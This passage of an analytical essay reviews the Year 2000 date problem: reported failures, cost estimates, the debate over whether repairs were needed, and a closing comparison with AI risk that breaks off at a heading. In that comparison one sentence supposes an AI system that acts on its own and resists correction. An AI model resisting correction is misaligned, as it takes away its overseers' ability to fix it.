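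The date change at midnight Greenwich Mean Time also stopped wind-shear alert systems at eight sites, including Atlanta, Chicago, Denver and New York's LaGuardia. These systems warn of sudden wind changes that can endanger aircraft near the ground. Staff took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes to restart them. The FAA said no problem with its systems had affected safety, but it had no backup for the alerts, and GAO pointed out that the failure could have affected flights in severe weather. Ten minutes after the date change, a weather display system began sending data dated 2010 and could not update 13 stations that served pilots.

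Medicare had trouble with its partners' computers, including those of the 872 submitters who sent the 50,475 misdated claims. One contractor received about 11,000 such claims in the first two weeks of January and corrected the dates itself, until officials told it not to change claims without the providers' consent. A bank could not receive electronic payment instructions from six contractors, so the contractors sent the instructions on diskettes by overnight mail. The fault delayed at least $50 million in payments to hospitals and other providers by one day.

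Eleven states and territories reported date errors in the benefit programmes they ran with federal money. In Oregon an error delayed some payments by a day. Telephone systems in Florida and Kentucky could not process certain unemployment claims on 3 January, which affected about 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky. Guam had not replaced its old systems in time and processed food stamps and several other benefits by hand. On the Navajo Nation, seven of the eight servers that helped dispatch police failed. Staff worked manually while technicians repaired the servers, all of which were fixed by 19 January.

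Perhaps the most widespread fault affected credit card payments. More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded their payment software, so it charged customers twice, creating over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The software's supplier said it had told users about the upgrade the previous February. A fault at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago delayed about $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks until the next day. The bank processed about $5 billion in tax payments on the day of the fault.

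Some other failures had little effect. Five nuclear power plants had faults in functions such as weather monitoring and access control, but these did not affect safety or output. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, lost part of its train-tracking display and tracked the trains manually. In Delaware, 150 slot machines shut down at three racetracks. The security system at an empty federal building in Omaha stuck open until technicians turned back its clock.

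### What failed abroad

Some card terminals in Britain failed a few days before the New Year because they looked four days ahead. The fault affected about 5 per cent of bank-supplied terminals, and the government said it was largely over by 30 December. Kazakhstan reported that workers at a power station had been controlling part of the process by hand since 1 January because there was no money to replace old systems. Each generating unit had 250 devices to control. In Sudan, a software fault delayed communications between two banks by two days, and hospitals in Sri Lanka found that two blood analysers and a heart monitor could not handle the new date.

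The Senate committee also listed an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange and non-safety problems at a foreign nuclear plant. Koskinen later recalled a more worrying failure, in which the Japanese lost the ability to monitor the safety systems of their nuclear plants. The two nuclear accounts may describe the same event, in which case they differ on how serious it was.

On 3 January Bruce McConnell of the International Y2K Cooperation Center said there were still no reports of serious disruption anywhere. In International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K*, he predicted that more local faults would appear over the following weeks, but not all at once.

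### Comparing the forecast with the result

The Council's November forecast compares with the reported failures as follows:

| Area | Forecast in November 1999 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, telephones and banking | No major national breakdown | No date fault that stopped these industries providing critical services |
| 911 dispatch | Possible delays where repairs were unfinished | Problems in several localities |
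| Small businesses | Some failures | Duplicate card charges from over 7,000 merchants |
| Health care | Concern about hospitals | Misdated Medicare claims, mostly from providers that had not upgraded |
| Developing countries | Greatest risk of failures | Scattered faults, with no reported loss of service |

The Council was mostly right about where problems would occur in the United States, but its forecasts were vague. Its warning that some small businesses would have trouble, for example, was unlikely to prove wrong. Both the Council and the Senate committee were too pessimistic about developing countries, and the committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Koskinen told National Public Radio on 1 January that he was "pleasantly surprised" and had expected more trouble, according to Michigan Public (2024).

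Less than twelve hours after midnight reached the US mainland, officials were answering questions about whether the predictions had been overblown. Koskinen had expected this when he took the job, joking that people would ask what the fuss had been about if things went well and who was in charge if they went badly.

### Why the list is incomplete

Nobody knows how many date faults occurred. Two and a half weeks after the New Year, Koskinen said in International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that he had seen a list of about 90 worldwide. By the end of February, the Senate committee counted hundreds. The total also depends on what counts as one fault, since the duplicate card charges could be counted as one software error, 7,000 affected merchants or 470,000 wrong transactions.

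Companies had no duty to tell the Center about their faults and gained nothing by doing so. On 3 January Koskinen said some were probably having glitches without reporting them. The Center had asked mainly about incidents that reduced service. Its director encouraged organisations to mention smaller faults in a remarks section, but only some did. Information from abroad was even less complete, because American embassies could report whether the lights and telephones worked but could not check with every private company in the country.

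The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The 32 included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway. Some governments may have preferred to keep quiet, but the website, like the American system, focused on faults that reduced service. A government could therefore know about minor faults and still truthfully report that all was normal.

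News reports could be wrong too, as the false stories about the hospital and the Vogtle plant showed, and the committee could not verify its own list first-hand. The record is most reliable for large failures, because a long power cut or the closure of a major bank would have been almost impossible to hide. The absence of such failures from the reports is therefore good evidence that they did not happen, whatever the reason. The record is much less reliable for small errors that staff corrected privately and wrong data that nobody had yet noticed.

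### The Council's closing and what survived it

After 7 January the Center asked agencies only for a daily email, and it stopped asking for that at the end of the month. It returned to full operation from 28 February to 1 March because some programs might not recognise 29 February 2000 as a valid date. Louisiana's system for checking whether patients qualified for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, went down for about ten hours that day. The state had other ways to check and said no patient should have gone without care.

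The Council issued its final report, *The Journey to Y2K*, on 29 March 2000 and closed two days later, according to The IT Law Wiki. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* described the staff packing up. The Senate special committee had disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day.

Some of the Council's methods continued in computer security. A presidential directive of May 1998 had called for protecting essential services, such as energy and banking, from attack. The White House official in charge of that work told a GAO meeting in 2000 that his office was using the same kind of partnership with industry as the Council. His example was the new Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in the same industry could share information about threats and weaknesses. By mid-June 2000 the financial and telecommunications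 industries each had one, and officials expected several more by the end of the year. The approach did not come only from the Council, because the directive had already called for better communication with industry.

In 2000 members of Congress proposed a Cyber Security Information Act that borrowed many features from the 1998 disclosure law. The bill was meant to remove legal barriers to sharing computer security information between companies and the government. Companies had a similar fear of lawsuits in both cases.

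Other links were less formal. The Chief Information Officers Council and an association of state computing officials agreed to keep cooperating, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency considered using the Center's reporting system for other disasters. But no one took over Koskinen's role as a senior official with a single problem to manage. The Chief Information Officers Council had no staff or budget of its own and relied on whatever its member agencies provided. The Senate committee counted 15 agencies that shared the funding for infrastructure protection, with nine congressional committees overseeing them.

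GAO wanted to fill this gap with a permanent federal chief information officer. It concluded that leaders who gave the date problem their "undivided attention" had been pivotal to the government's success, and that computer security needed the same kind of leadership. The OMB official who oversaw information policy, a post Katzen had once held, still had many other duties.

OMB disagreed that the government needed the new post. It thought a fixed deadline had made the date problem simpler to manage than computer security. That was a fair objection to treating the Council as a template, but it did not answer GAO's point about attention, because a harder problem was unlikely to need less of a senior official's time. A permanent officer could have used Koskinen's methods, such as regular reports and visits to agency heads, but would have had no deadline like 1 January 2000 to make agencies finish.

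## Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

The New Year may have passed quietly because people had repaired the systems that mattered, or because the date problem was never very dangerous. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests before 2000, failures during 1999, and countries and firms that did little repair work, and it supports different answers for different kinds of system.

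### What the work cost

The usual estimate of American spending on Y2K is about $100 billion, or about $365 per resident. Brown and Campbell (1999) produced it for the Commerce Department in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, but called the total "difficult to estimate". The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gave the department's total as $114 billion for 1995 to 2001. The federal part, about $8.5 billion, is more reliable because agencies reported their costs to OMB every quarter.

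Other estimates varied widely. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected several, and Koskinen had his own figure for the world:

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | $100 billion | none |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | none |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | none | $500 billion |
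| Koskinen | none | $200 billion |

Koskinen reached his $200 billion estimate by doubling the Commerce Department's figure, assuming that the United States had spent nearly half the world's total. He told International Information Programs that the early forecasts of $300 billion to $600 billion were "pretty much guesses". The attributions are also unreliable. A column reprinted in Gulf Times credits the International Y2K Cooperation Center with an estimate of $300 billion to $500 billion, but the center put private spending worldwide at $200 billion in the summary of its final report.

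Many organisations estimated their repair costs at a dollar per line of code. The price then fell to a few cents a line as automatic tools improved, so estimates based on the early price could be far too high.

An exact total would still not show what the date problem cost, because some of the money bought things that organisations wanted anyway. Koskinen said many companies had replaced old systems that they would have replaced within two or three years, and that federal agencies had done so in 20 to 25 per cent of cases. Brown and Campbell agreed that some purchases had only been made early, but thought the rest had taken money from more productive investment. In *Y2K*, a New Zealand newspaper-style column, Rankin (2000) argued that companies would never have reviewed their ageing software without the date problem, and that the review would bring society a high return, though he admitted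 that nobody could measure that return.

### Faults that testers caught

Koskinen argued that the work had averted serious harm at large organisations. In January 2000 he accepted that many smaller ones had managed with late, improvised repairs. But big banks had needed several years to get through millions of lines of code, and federal agencies, which had coordinated their work since 1995, were still repairing systems in mid-1999. If everyone had stopped at the beginning of 1998, he said, "the world as we knew it would end". He said the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000, banks could not have calculated what they owed, and payroll systems would have failed.

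The stock exchange is an awkward example because, according to the column in Gulf Times, it had finished fixing its own systems by 1995. It might still have closed if brokers or banks had failed. Koskinen had better evidence from Los Angeles County, which checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped, including those that paid its staff and benefit claimants.

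*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that people found in time. Martyn Thomas had led the international Year 2000 work of the consultancy Deloitte and later audited the programme at Britain's air traffic control service. One fault would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. BP Exploration told its consultants that one fault on its oil platforms justified its whole Year 2000 programme.

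These examples show that the date problem was real. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the repairs prevented, because a test can show that a system will fail without showing how long staff would need to restore it. The Swedish reactor, for instance, shut down, which is expensive but safer than running out of control. The examples also come from people who ran or sold the repairs and picked the most striking cases.

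The food company Kraft gave a fuller account, which included the equipment that passed. It tested 832 industrial controllers, small computers that run machinery, and found that about 10 per cent used dates. Of those, 4 per cent, or about three controllers, had faults. Kraft still treated all of them as critical, because if it could not confirm that food was properly cooked, it would have had to stop a production line and destroy the food.

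Thomas also described a fault that testers missed. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some were at high risk but were told they needed no further testing. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. This is strong evidence against fix on failure for medical records, because the system kept running and nobody knew it needed fixing.

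His list of other failures after the New Year calls for more caution. It includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, one of them the United States. The official record for the United States shows only faults at five plants, and these did not affect safety or output.

### The case that the threat was overstated

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in newspaper columns in 1999 that the date problem might never cause serious trouble. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), he concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the problem had been wasted. He reasoned that computers had always made mistakes, so organisations knew how to work around them. Where failure would be dangerous, engineers already used independent backups or designed equipment to stop safely. A level-crossing barrier, for example, drops when it loses power.

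He also argued that programmers careless enough to store two-digit years had probably mishandled 29 February too, so computers must have produced wrong dates every four years since the 1960s, yet he had heard of no serious consequences. But a leap-year error usually puts a date out by one day, rather than the hundred years of the century error. Thomas also reported that at the end of 1996 the control program at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of the year, and the resulting shutdown damaged equipment.

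Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, reached a similar conclusion about smaller organisations before anyone knew the outcome. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), published on 11 December, reported what the university had found in more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. He thought they resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses because between them they treated patients, ran particle accelerators and housed students.

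Most of the faulty systems were personal computers that would work again once someone reset the date. Some machines would print a wrong date that their users could ignore. The university had to replace several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms, but it could have coped without them. If an electronic lock failed, for instance, staff could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. None of the faults would have seriously affected the university if it had ignored them until January. Anderson concluded that if the university had done nothing, "we would not have been much worse off".

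Anderson's evidence is better than most of what either side offered, because he counted the harmless faults and committed himself in advance. But manufacturers had already supplied corrections for the university's most expensive equipment, so even if the university had done nothing, it would have relied on their repairs. Anderson also did not extend his reassurance to big companies. He had worked in a bank and still thought a bank might fail to repair its central systems and collapse.

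There were sceptics in government too. According to The Canberra Times, Australia's foreign affairs department told the cabinet in March 1999 that up to half of governments and companies worldwide might have a mission-critical failure. The Australian Treasury called the submission "overly pessimistic" and expected a small economic effect. It was right, but it had based its forecast partly on firms knowing the date and having time to prepare, so the forecast does not show that the preparations were unnecessary.

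### A narrower disagreement

The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin exempted "a few mission-critical systems requiring continuous real-time availability" from fix on failure. Twenty-five years after the rollover, in the comments on his blog post *Y2K*, he accepted that the repairs had succeeded for big organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates. He objected to what happened elsewhere. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

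Thomas admitted that suppliers had forced customers into needless upgrades. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. He thought people had exaggerated the threat to some extent, partly to sell things and partly to get managers to act.

They still disagreed about large systems that did not run continuously, such as payroll, tax and benefits. Quiggin would have left most of these until they failed, since a payroll run can wait a day. But repairs might have taken longer than that. A programmer who replied to his blog post recalled spending over a month on a single subtle fault at Google. Another, who had worked on laboratory software, pointed out that blood samples spoil while a backlog builds.

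These are anecdotes, but the years federal agencies spent on such systems support them. An agency that had waited for its benefit system to fail could have fixed an obvious error quickly, but it would have had to find the other errors while millions of people waited for money. The case for repairing large, old systems in advance is therefore strong.

### What a quiet 1999 could prove

Quiggin's most precise argument used a forecast from Gartner, which had done much to publicise the danger. Many programs processed future dates, so failures could occur before 2000 began. An earlier working paper by Quiggin (2004), also called *The Y2K scare*, gives Gartner's full forecast, in which 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of that year. By this forecast, 2000 should have had about twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody had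 reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin argued that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

A calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that N critical failures are due to happen and that each has a 35 per cent chance of occurring in 1999, independently of the others. The chance that none occurs that year is then 0.65^N. Gartner's percentage also varied. In May 1999 one of its vice presidents put the share of failures before the rollover at about 25 per cent, according to Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999). With that figure, the chance becomes 0.75^N.

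| Critical failures due (N) | Chance of a quiet 1999 at 35% | Chance of a quiet 1999 at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 75% |
| 3 | 27% | 42% |
| 7 | 5% | 13% |
| 11 | 1% | 4% |

If seven failures were due, the chance of a quiet 1999 was 5 per cent on the first forecast. The quiet was therefore good evidence against seven or more failures but poor evidence against two or three, which could matter a great deal if one was the failure of a national power grid. On the second forecast, the chance was that low only if at least 11 failures were due.

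Prior repairs weaken the argument further. Suppose owners had already fixed 80 per cent of the faults that would have struck in 1999. Each of the original seven failures would then have only a 7 per cent chance of appearing that year (20 per cent of 35), and the chance of seeing none would be 0.93^7, or about 60 per cent. A quiet 1999 would be the most likely result even if all seven dangers had been real. The chance would fall below 5 per cent only if there were at least 42 such failures. If owners had repaired later faults at the same rate, a quiet 1999 would still be a good sign for 2000, but it would not show that the repairs had been unnecessary.

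Linked failures have a similar effect. If all seven systems contain the same faulty part, they will fail together, and the chance of a quiet 1999 goes back up to 65 per cent. Electricity companies worried about this kind of failure because their protective relays might all misread the date at the same instant.

Gartner's 35 per cent was also an average over all failures, and budgets and expiry dates involve future dates much more often than machinery does. A controller that reads only the current date would not be expected to fail early. If only 5 per cent of failures in critical controls occurred in 1999, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that none of seven independent failures occurred that year.

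The low number of failures in 1999 was a good reason to worry less about financial software that had already processed dates in 2000. Quiggin was right that officials should have taken more notice of this evidence. But it showed much less about power stations, or about what would have happened without the repairs.

### Quiet in repaired and unrepaired systems

The quiet New Year itself raises the same difficulty. Suppose that on the "serious" view an unrepaired country has a 60 per cent chance of visible disruption, and full repairs cut this to 5 per cent. On the "overstated" view the chances are 5 per cent without repairs and 1 per cent with them. These numbers are invented, and so are those for a partly repaired country, but they show how the reasoning works. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely, and then sees one quiet country, should change their mind as follows:

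| State of the country | Chance of quiet if the threat was serious | Chance of quiet if it was overstated | New probability that it was overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| Partly repaired | 80% | 97% | 55% |
| Unrepaired | 40% | 95% | 70% |

The last column is the chance of quiet on the overstated view divided by the sum of the two chances. For a fully repaired country that is 99 divided by 194, or 51 per cent. Quiet there barely changes the probability that the overstated view is right, because quiet was likely on both views. Even ten fully repaired countries, if independent, would raise that probability only to about 60 per cent, while two unrepaired ones would raise it to 85 per cent.

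The lack of serious failures in the United States is therefore weak evidence for either Koskinen or his critics. The same outcome in Italy could be much stronger evidence, depending on how much repair work Italians had done.

### Italy and other late starters

Quiggin writes that Italy was generally considered the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the problem was. Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Computerworld reported testimony in the United States that Germany and Japan, which had also started late, were at risk of failure. None of these countries had serious disruption.

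The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem offered four explanations for the quiet abroad:

- Outsiders had poor information about how far other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared.
- Late starters did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, using what others had learned. Many simply set their clocks back.
- Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed the host countries to prepare.
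- Contingency plans worked better than expected, with staff standing by or running equipment by hand.

Quiggin responded to similar arguments made in the Council's final report. He thought low dependence on computers might explain why very poor countries had few problems, but he called that explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He also argued that countries with old mainframes should have had the worst trouble if the usual account of the problem was right. He did not see how learning from others could replace detailed checks of huge numbers of separate devices, and said that if it could, Australia should have waited and done the same.

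His reply about Italy's computers is convincing, but his reply about shared learning is less so, because the early starters had discovered which devices needed no checking. Koskinen gave the example of lifts. Engineers spent about a year testing them and found no date problem, so a country that started in 1999 could skip testing its lifts. Late starters also benefited from falling repair prices. Rankin added that Americans designed much of the software Italy used, so a correction made in the United States often protected Italians too.

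Waiting may have been a good strategy for Australia in hindsight, but it would have been risky. In 1996 experts expected the price of repairs to rise above $4 a line of code by 1998, because programmers would be scarce. And if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to borrow.

Italy had also done more than the "little or nothing" that Quiggin said European countries had done. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center showing that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 per telephone line, a rough measure of how much technology a country had, and Italy spent $97. The comparison overstates Italy's relative effort, since Americans had spent heavily before 1999. But half the American rate could have paid for a lot of repairs at the lower prices of 1999.

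Italy therefore belongs in the middle row of the table, and its quiet New Year is only modest evidence that the threat was overstated. Bulgaria looks like a better test. The International Y2K Cooperation Center put Bulgaria's spending at $2 on the same index, compared with $318 for Sweden. But many poorer countries still ran their power and telephone networks on analogue equipment that did not use dates, and the Senate committee admitted that outsiders knew little about how automated those networks were.

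The Senate's explanations also partly support Quiggin. Setting a clock back is a cheap, temporary repair, and keeping staff ready to take over by hand is close to fix on failure. If those methods were enough for many foreign utilities, some American organisations probably did more than they needed to. The forecasters were certainly too pessimistic about these countries, whatever the reason they had so few failures.

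### Small firms and the failures nobody noticed

Small firms come closer to a group that made no repairs. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that half of small and medium-sized businesses and over 90 per cent of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem. As late as August, more than a quarter of small firms in one survey planned to do nothing, yet there was no wave of closures in January 2000.

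The Council wrote in its final report, which Quiggin quotes, that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had date failures, and "virtually all of them" had gone unnoticed by the public. The Council thought this showed that most such problems "could be fixed without people being inconvenienced". Quiggin took this as an admission that fix on failure had worked and would also have suited most systems in large organisations.

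The survey supports both sides. So many firms had failures that the defect must have been widespread, and so few people noticed that the typical failure must have been minor. But the survey is a poor guide to large organisations in January 2000. The early failures came a few at a time, when programmers were already working on date problems and could deal with them. Without any repairs, many more would have come in the same weeks. The survey also reflects typical failures, while the argument for repairing a bank or a benefit system depends on rare, very damaging ones.

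For small firms themselves, the evidence favours the sceptics. These firms could write invoices by hand for a week, and suppliers sent corrections for much of their software. The 7,000 merchants whose payment software charged customers twice had ignored such a correction. The double charges were a nuisance but could be reversed. Anderson thought that the average small business owner who had done nothing "has probably acted quite rationally". The exceptions were firms that depended on one machine or handled something dangerous, such as the small chemical companies that nobody had managed to survey.

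### Embedded chips

Forecasts about embedded chips changed more than any others. In late 1998 and early 1999, people expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. The Senate committee reported that analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 had lowered the predicted rate to 0.001 per cent. For 25 billion chips, the lower of the usual estimates, the forecast fell from at least 500 million failures to 250,000.

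Some early figures counted different things. Thomas cites a British government report in which about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed tests, but between 50 and 80 per cent of sophisticated ones did. A system may contain many chips, and it can fail a test by printing the wrong date in a log. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that people too seldom asked "So what?" when they heard that equipment was not ready. In power and telephone networks, a failure often gave managers wrong information without interrupting service.

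Quiggin had a good reason to doubt the early forecasts even without tests. Many devices lose their date when someone changes the battery, so a device that needed the right date to work would fail at the first battery change. But the computers that collected information from the chips could still have date problems. Koskinen explained that the chips in airport runway lights were fine, but the control system that timed the lights had a date problem. He said the fear about chips had been useful because it led engineers to check these control systems, which they had neglected while they worked on financial software.

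The first rounds of testing were therefore worth doing, since nobody could have learned the true failure rate without them. Much of the later checking repeated work done by others. Anderson described hundreds of British hospitals, clinics and research institutes writing to the same manufacturers and getting the same evasive letters from the manufacturers' lawyers. Britain's Medical Devices Agency had refused to set up a central source of information because it could not verify the manufacturers' claims. The American website on medical devices and the 1998 disclosure law reduced this duplication in the United States, but they arrived when many organisations were well into their own tests.

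### What people could have known in 1998

The evidence best supports the view that large old systems needed repair, but that much of the checking of small firms and embedded chips achieved little. This judgement relies on information from 2000, and a precaution can be sensible when it is taken even if it later proves unnecessary.

Anderson recorded his own estimates in July 1998, when he was more worried than he later became. He gave a 5 per cent chance to serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days or a failure of the banking system. He gave 15 per cent to significant but lesser disruption, 60 per cent to harm mainly through business failures abroad, and 20 per cent to no measurable economic damage. He described these estimates as fairly typical of engineers who worked on the problem.

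If the only benefit of the $100 billion in repairs was to eliminate a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the disaster would have had to cost at least $2 trillion for the spending to break even. That is a demanding test, and it shows that "better safe than sorry" could not justify unlimited spending. But the repairs also prevented many smaller losses, and the 5 per cent risk was for a whole country. When a bank set its clocks forward and its accounting system failed, the chance that the system would fail in January was close to 100 per cent, so the bank did not need a national forecast to justify repairing it.

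The Senate committee and Quiggin also judged the decision as of different times, so both could be right. The committee thought the effort justified because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing less would be too dangerous. Quiggin thought that there was enough evidence for fix on failure early in 1999 and that it was "clearly decisive" by the middle of the year. According to the Commerce Department's figures, Americans spent $29 billion on the problem in 1999, about a quarter of the total. If they spent it evenly over the year, only about $15 billion came after the evidence that he considered decisive.

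His criticism therefore applies best to the last stage of the work, when organisations kept checking minor equipment even though test results were reassuring. It is much weaker against Clinton's decision to appoint Koskinen in February 1998, when nobody knew the failure rate of embedded chips and fewer than half of the government's mission-critical systems were ready.

### Who would have taken the blame

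Quiggin used managers' incentives to explain why the later checking would continue even if it achieved little. A manager who argued for fix on failure would get modest thanks for saving money, but would take the blame if a system broke down. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like success whether or not the repairs had been needed. The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive to repair everything, especially in the United States, where juries had little sympathy for organisations that ignored a known risk. He thought this helped to explain why English-speaking countries, with their similar legal systems, spent the most.

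Koskinen made nearly the same point while defending the spending. If a company had a major failure in January 2000, he said, its head could not answer, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." He also said he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that thought it had wasted its money. That is weak evidence if Quiggin is right, because none of these companies had any reason to say the money was wasted.

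In Government Executive, Koskinen called his post "the greatest bag holder job in the world" because he would get the blame for a disaster and little credit for a quiet New Year. Taken together, his and Quiggin's accounts suggest that officials faced no punishment for spending too much on prevention, but no reward for preventing a disaster either. People already responsible for a system were therefore likely to do too much, while others had good reason to avoid taking responsibility. This fits the administration's resistance to appointing anyone before 1998.

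The incentive that Quiggin describes appeared only once the date problem was famous. Before then, people who warned of the problem were not always safe from blame. In 1986 Anderson worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software. His boss pointed out that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. The bank's leaders were furious because the board had already approved the project, and he resigned the following February. The bank later spent a fortune on the repair.

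The amount of excessive checking also varied between industries. Brown and Campbell expected firms in competitive markets to accept some risk of failure, because they could not easily pass the cost of repairs on to customers. Regulated companies and government agencies could pass it on, and a long failure there would harm many other people, so they had reason to look for every fault. If that is correct, the most excessive checking probably happened at some of the organisations where a failure would have mattered most.

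### The evaluation nobody did

No government seriously studied whether the work had been worth its cost. According to Quiggin, Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of national spending was 17 pages long, and the Council's final report was about 30 pages without its appendixes. Neither report compared costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin could still find almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the problem had been, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate had changed their mind.

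Several kinds of data could have settled much of the argument, and the most useful would have come from running the old programs. A bank or benefits agency could have kept an unrepaired copy of its software on a separate computer, run the real transactions of January 2000 through it, and recorded what went wrong and how long programmers took to fix it. This would have tested fix on failure on the large systems the two sides disagreed about, without putting customers at risk.

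Researchers could have compared small firms that had prepared with firms of the same size and industry that had not, by asking both groups in the spring of 2000 about lost sales, wrong records and repair bills. The surveys that found failures in over 70 per cent of companies could have included a question about the cost of each failure. Researchers could also have studied how much Italian banks and utilities repaired in late 1999 and how much they relied on repairs by suppliers abroad.

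Repair teams had also tested millions of devices and programs. A shared record of the faults they found, noting whether each would have stopped a service, corrupted data or only printed a wrong date, would have shown which checks were worth making. It would have been easiest to compile while the teams still existed, but organisations disbanded them within months. The Council and the other bodies with the best contacts for collecting the information closed even sooner.

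## Where AI risk resembles the date problem and where it does not

No government worked out whether the Year 2000 repairs were worth their cost, so people who argue about AI can treat the episode as a false alarm or as a success to copy, whichever suits them.

### Y2K in arguments about AI

Smith (2026) treats AI and Y2K as false alarms in the headline, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, and says in the subheading that the country should modernise "but safely". In *Do I Worry about AI?*, Noll (2026) lists the Y2K crisis with virtual reality and the metaverse among things that were supposed to change everything. He worries less about AI than about people's readiness "to scare themselves". Both comparisons hold only if little would have gone wrong without the Y2K repairs.

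Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but thinks fear of it set off a spending frenzy, which companies are now repeating with AI. This view is closer to the evidence, which supports the repair of large old systems but does not support much of the later checking of minor equipment.

The forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, written by someone who works on software maintenance, treats the response to the date problem as a success. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) The post builds on Martyn Thomas's account of the faults that testers caught, and contrasts the Year 2000 work with the poor response to COVID in March 2020. It assumes that the repairs prevented serious harm and accepts Thomas's view that late starters benefited from other people's work.

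A writer's view of Y2K does not determine their view of AI. In late 2023, the week after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, the columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* that people should focus on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". She thought the Y2K danger was imaginary but still wanted people to be alarmed about AI.

A sceptic who argues from a harmless Y2K to harmless AI also has to show that whatever made date faults mild applies to AI. Quiggin's main reason for thinking them mild was that organisations were used to computer errors and could work around them. They may be able to work around a chatbot that gets a shop's opening hours wrong, but this is less convincing for a system that acts on its own and resists correction. People who want to copy the Council also have to show that its methods would suit AI, because those methods relied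 on features of the date problem that AI may lack.

### Deadline, defect, repair and test

The Council relied heavily on its deadline, which GAO and Horn's staff used to show that agencies were late. Nobody can say when an AI system will become capable of causing a catastrophe, or exactly which abilities it would need.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this kind of uncertainty discourages cooperation. The paper cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players contribute to a common effort and all suffer if the total falls short of a threshold. When players don't know where the threshold is, or what crossing it would do, contributions collapse. Each player expects the others to hold back, even if everyone would prefer to cooperate.

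The date problem fits this only partly. Organisations knew the date and made the repairs even though nobody could forecast the damage. They probably did so because a bank, for example, got much of the benefit of fixing its own computers, whatever other banks did.

A government could create deadlines for AI by requiring checks before each new model's release. But companies choose their release dates, and a model could do harm while its makers were still testing it.

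Koskinen could tell governors to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" because their staff all understood the question the same way. OMB could likewise ask every agency for the same counts. There is less agreement about AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, that allies and rivals "disagree over basic facts". Mengesha adds that AI harms often have no clear boundaries. For example, a cyberattack might spread to a biology laboratory's safety controls, or psychological harm might build up slowly in a vulnerable group. An office for AI risk would have to decide which dangers it was responsible for before it could ask about progress.

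The Council also left repairs to the systems' owners, which was reasonable because they knew how to do the work. Leading AI companies list dangerous capabilities in published safety policies and promise to withhold any model that lacks the right safeguards. But Mengesha cites research finding that even sophisticated capability tests miss how risk develops in real use. A coordinator can press companies to use the methods they have. If those methods are inadequate, someone also has to pay for research, which was never part of Koskinen's job.

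Anyone could set a clock forward to see what the date problem would do if left unfixed. The Council's compliance percentages and end-to-end tests depended on this. Still, the discussion under the forum post seems to go too far in calling it probably the decisive advantage over COVID, since NORAD's alarming test did little to hurry the Defense Department. An evaluator can show that an AI model behaves badly in a particular test, but passing the test doesn't show that the model will behave well everywhere, so "99.9 per cent compliant" would have no clear meaning.

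### Costs, profits, attackers and an end date

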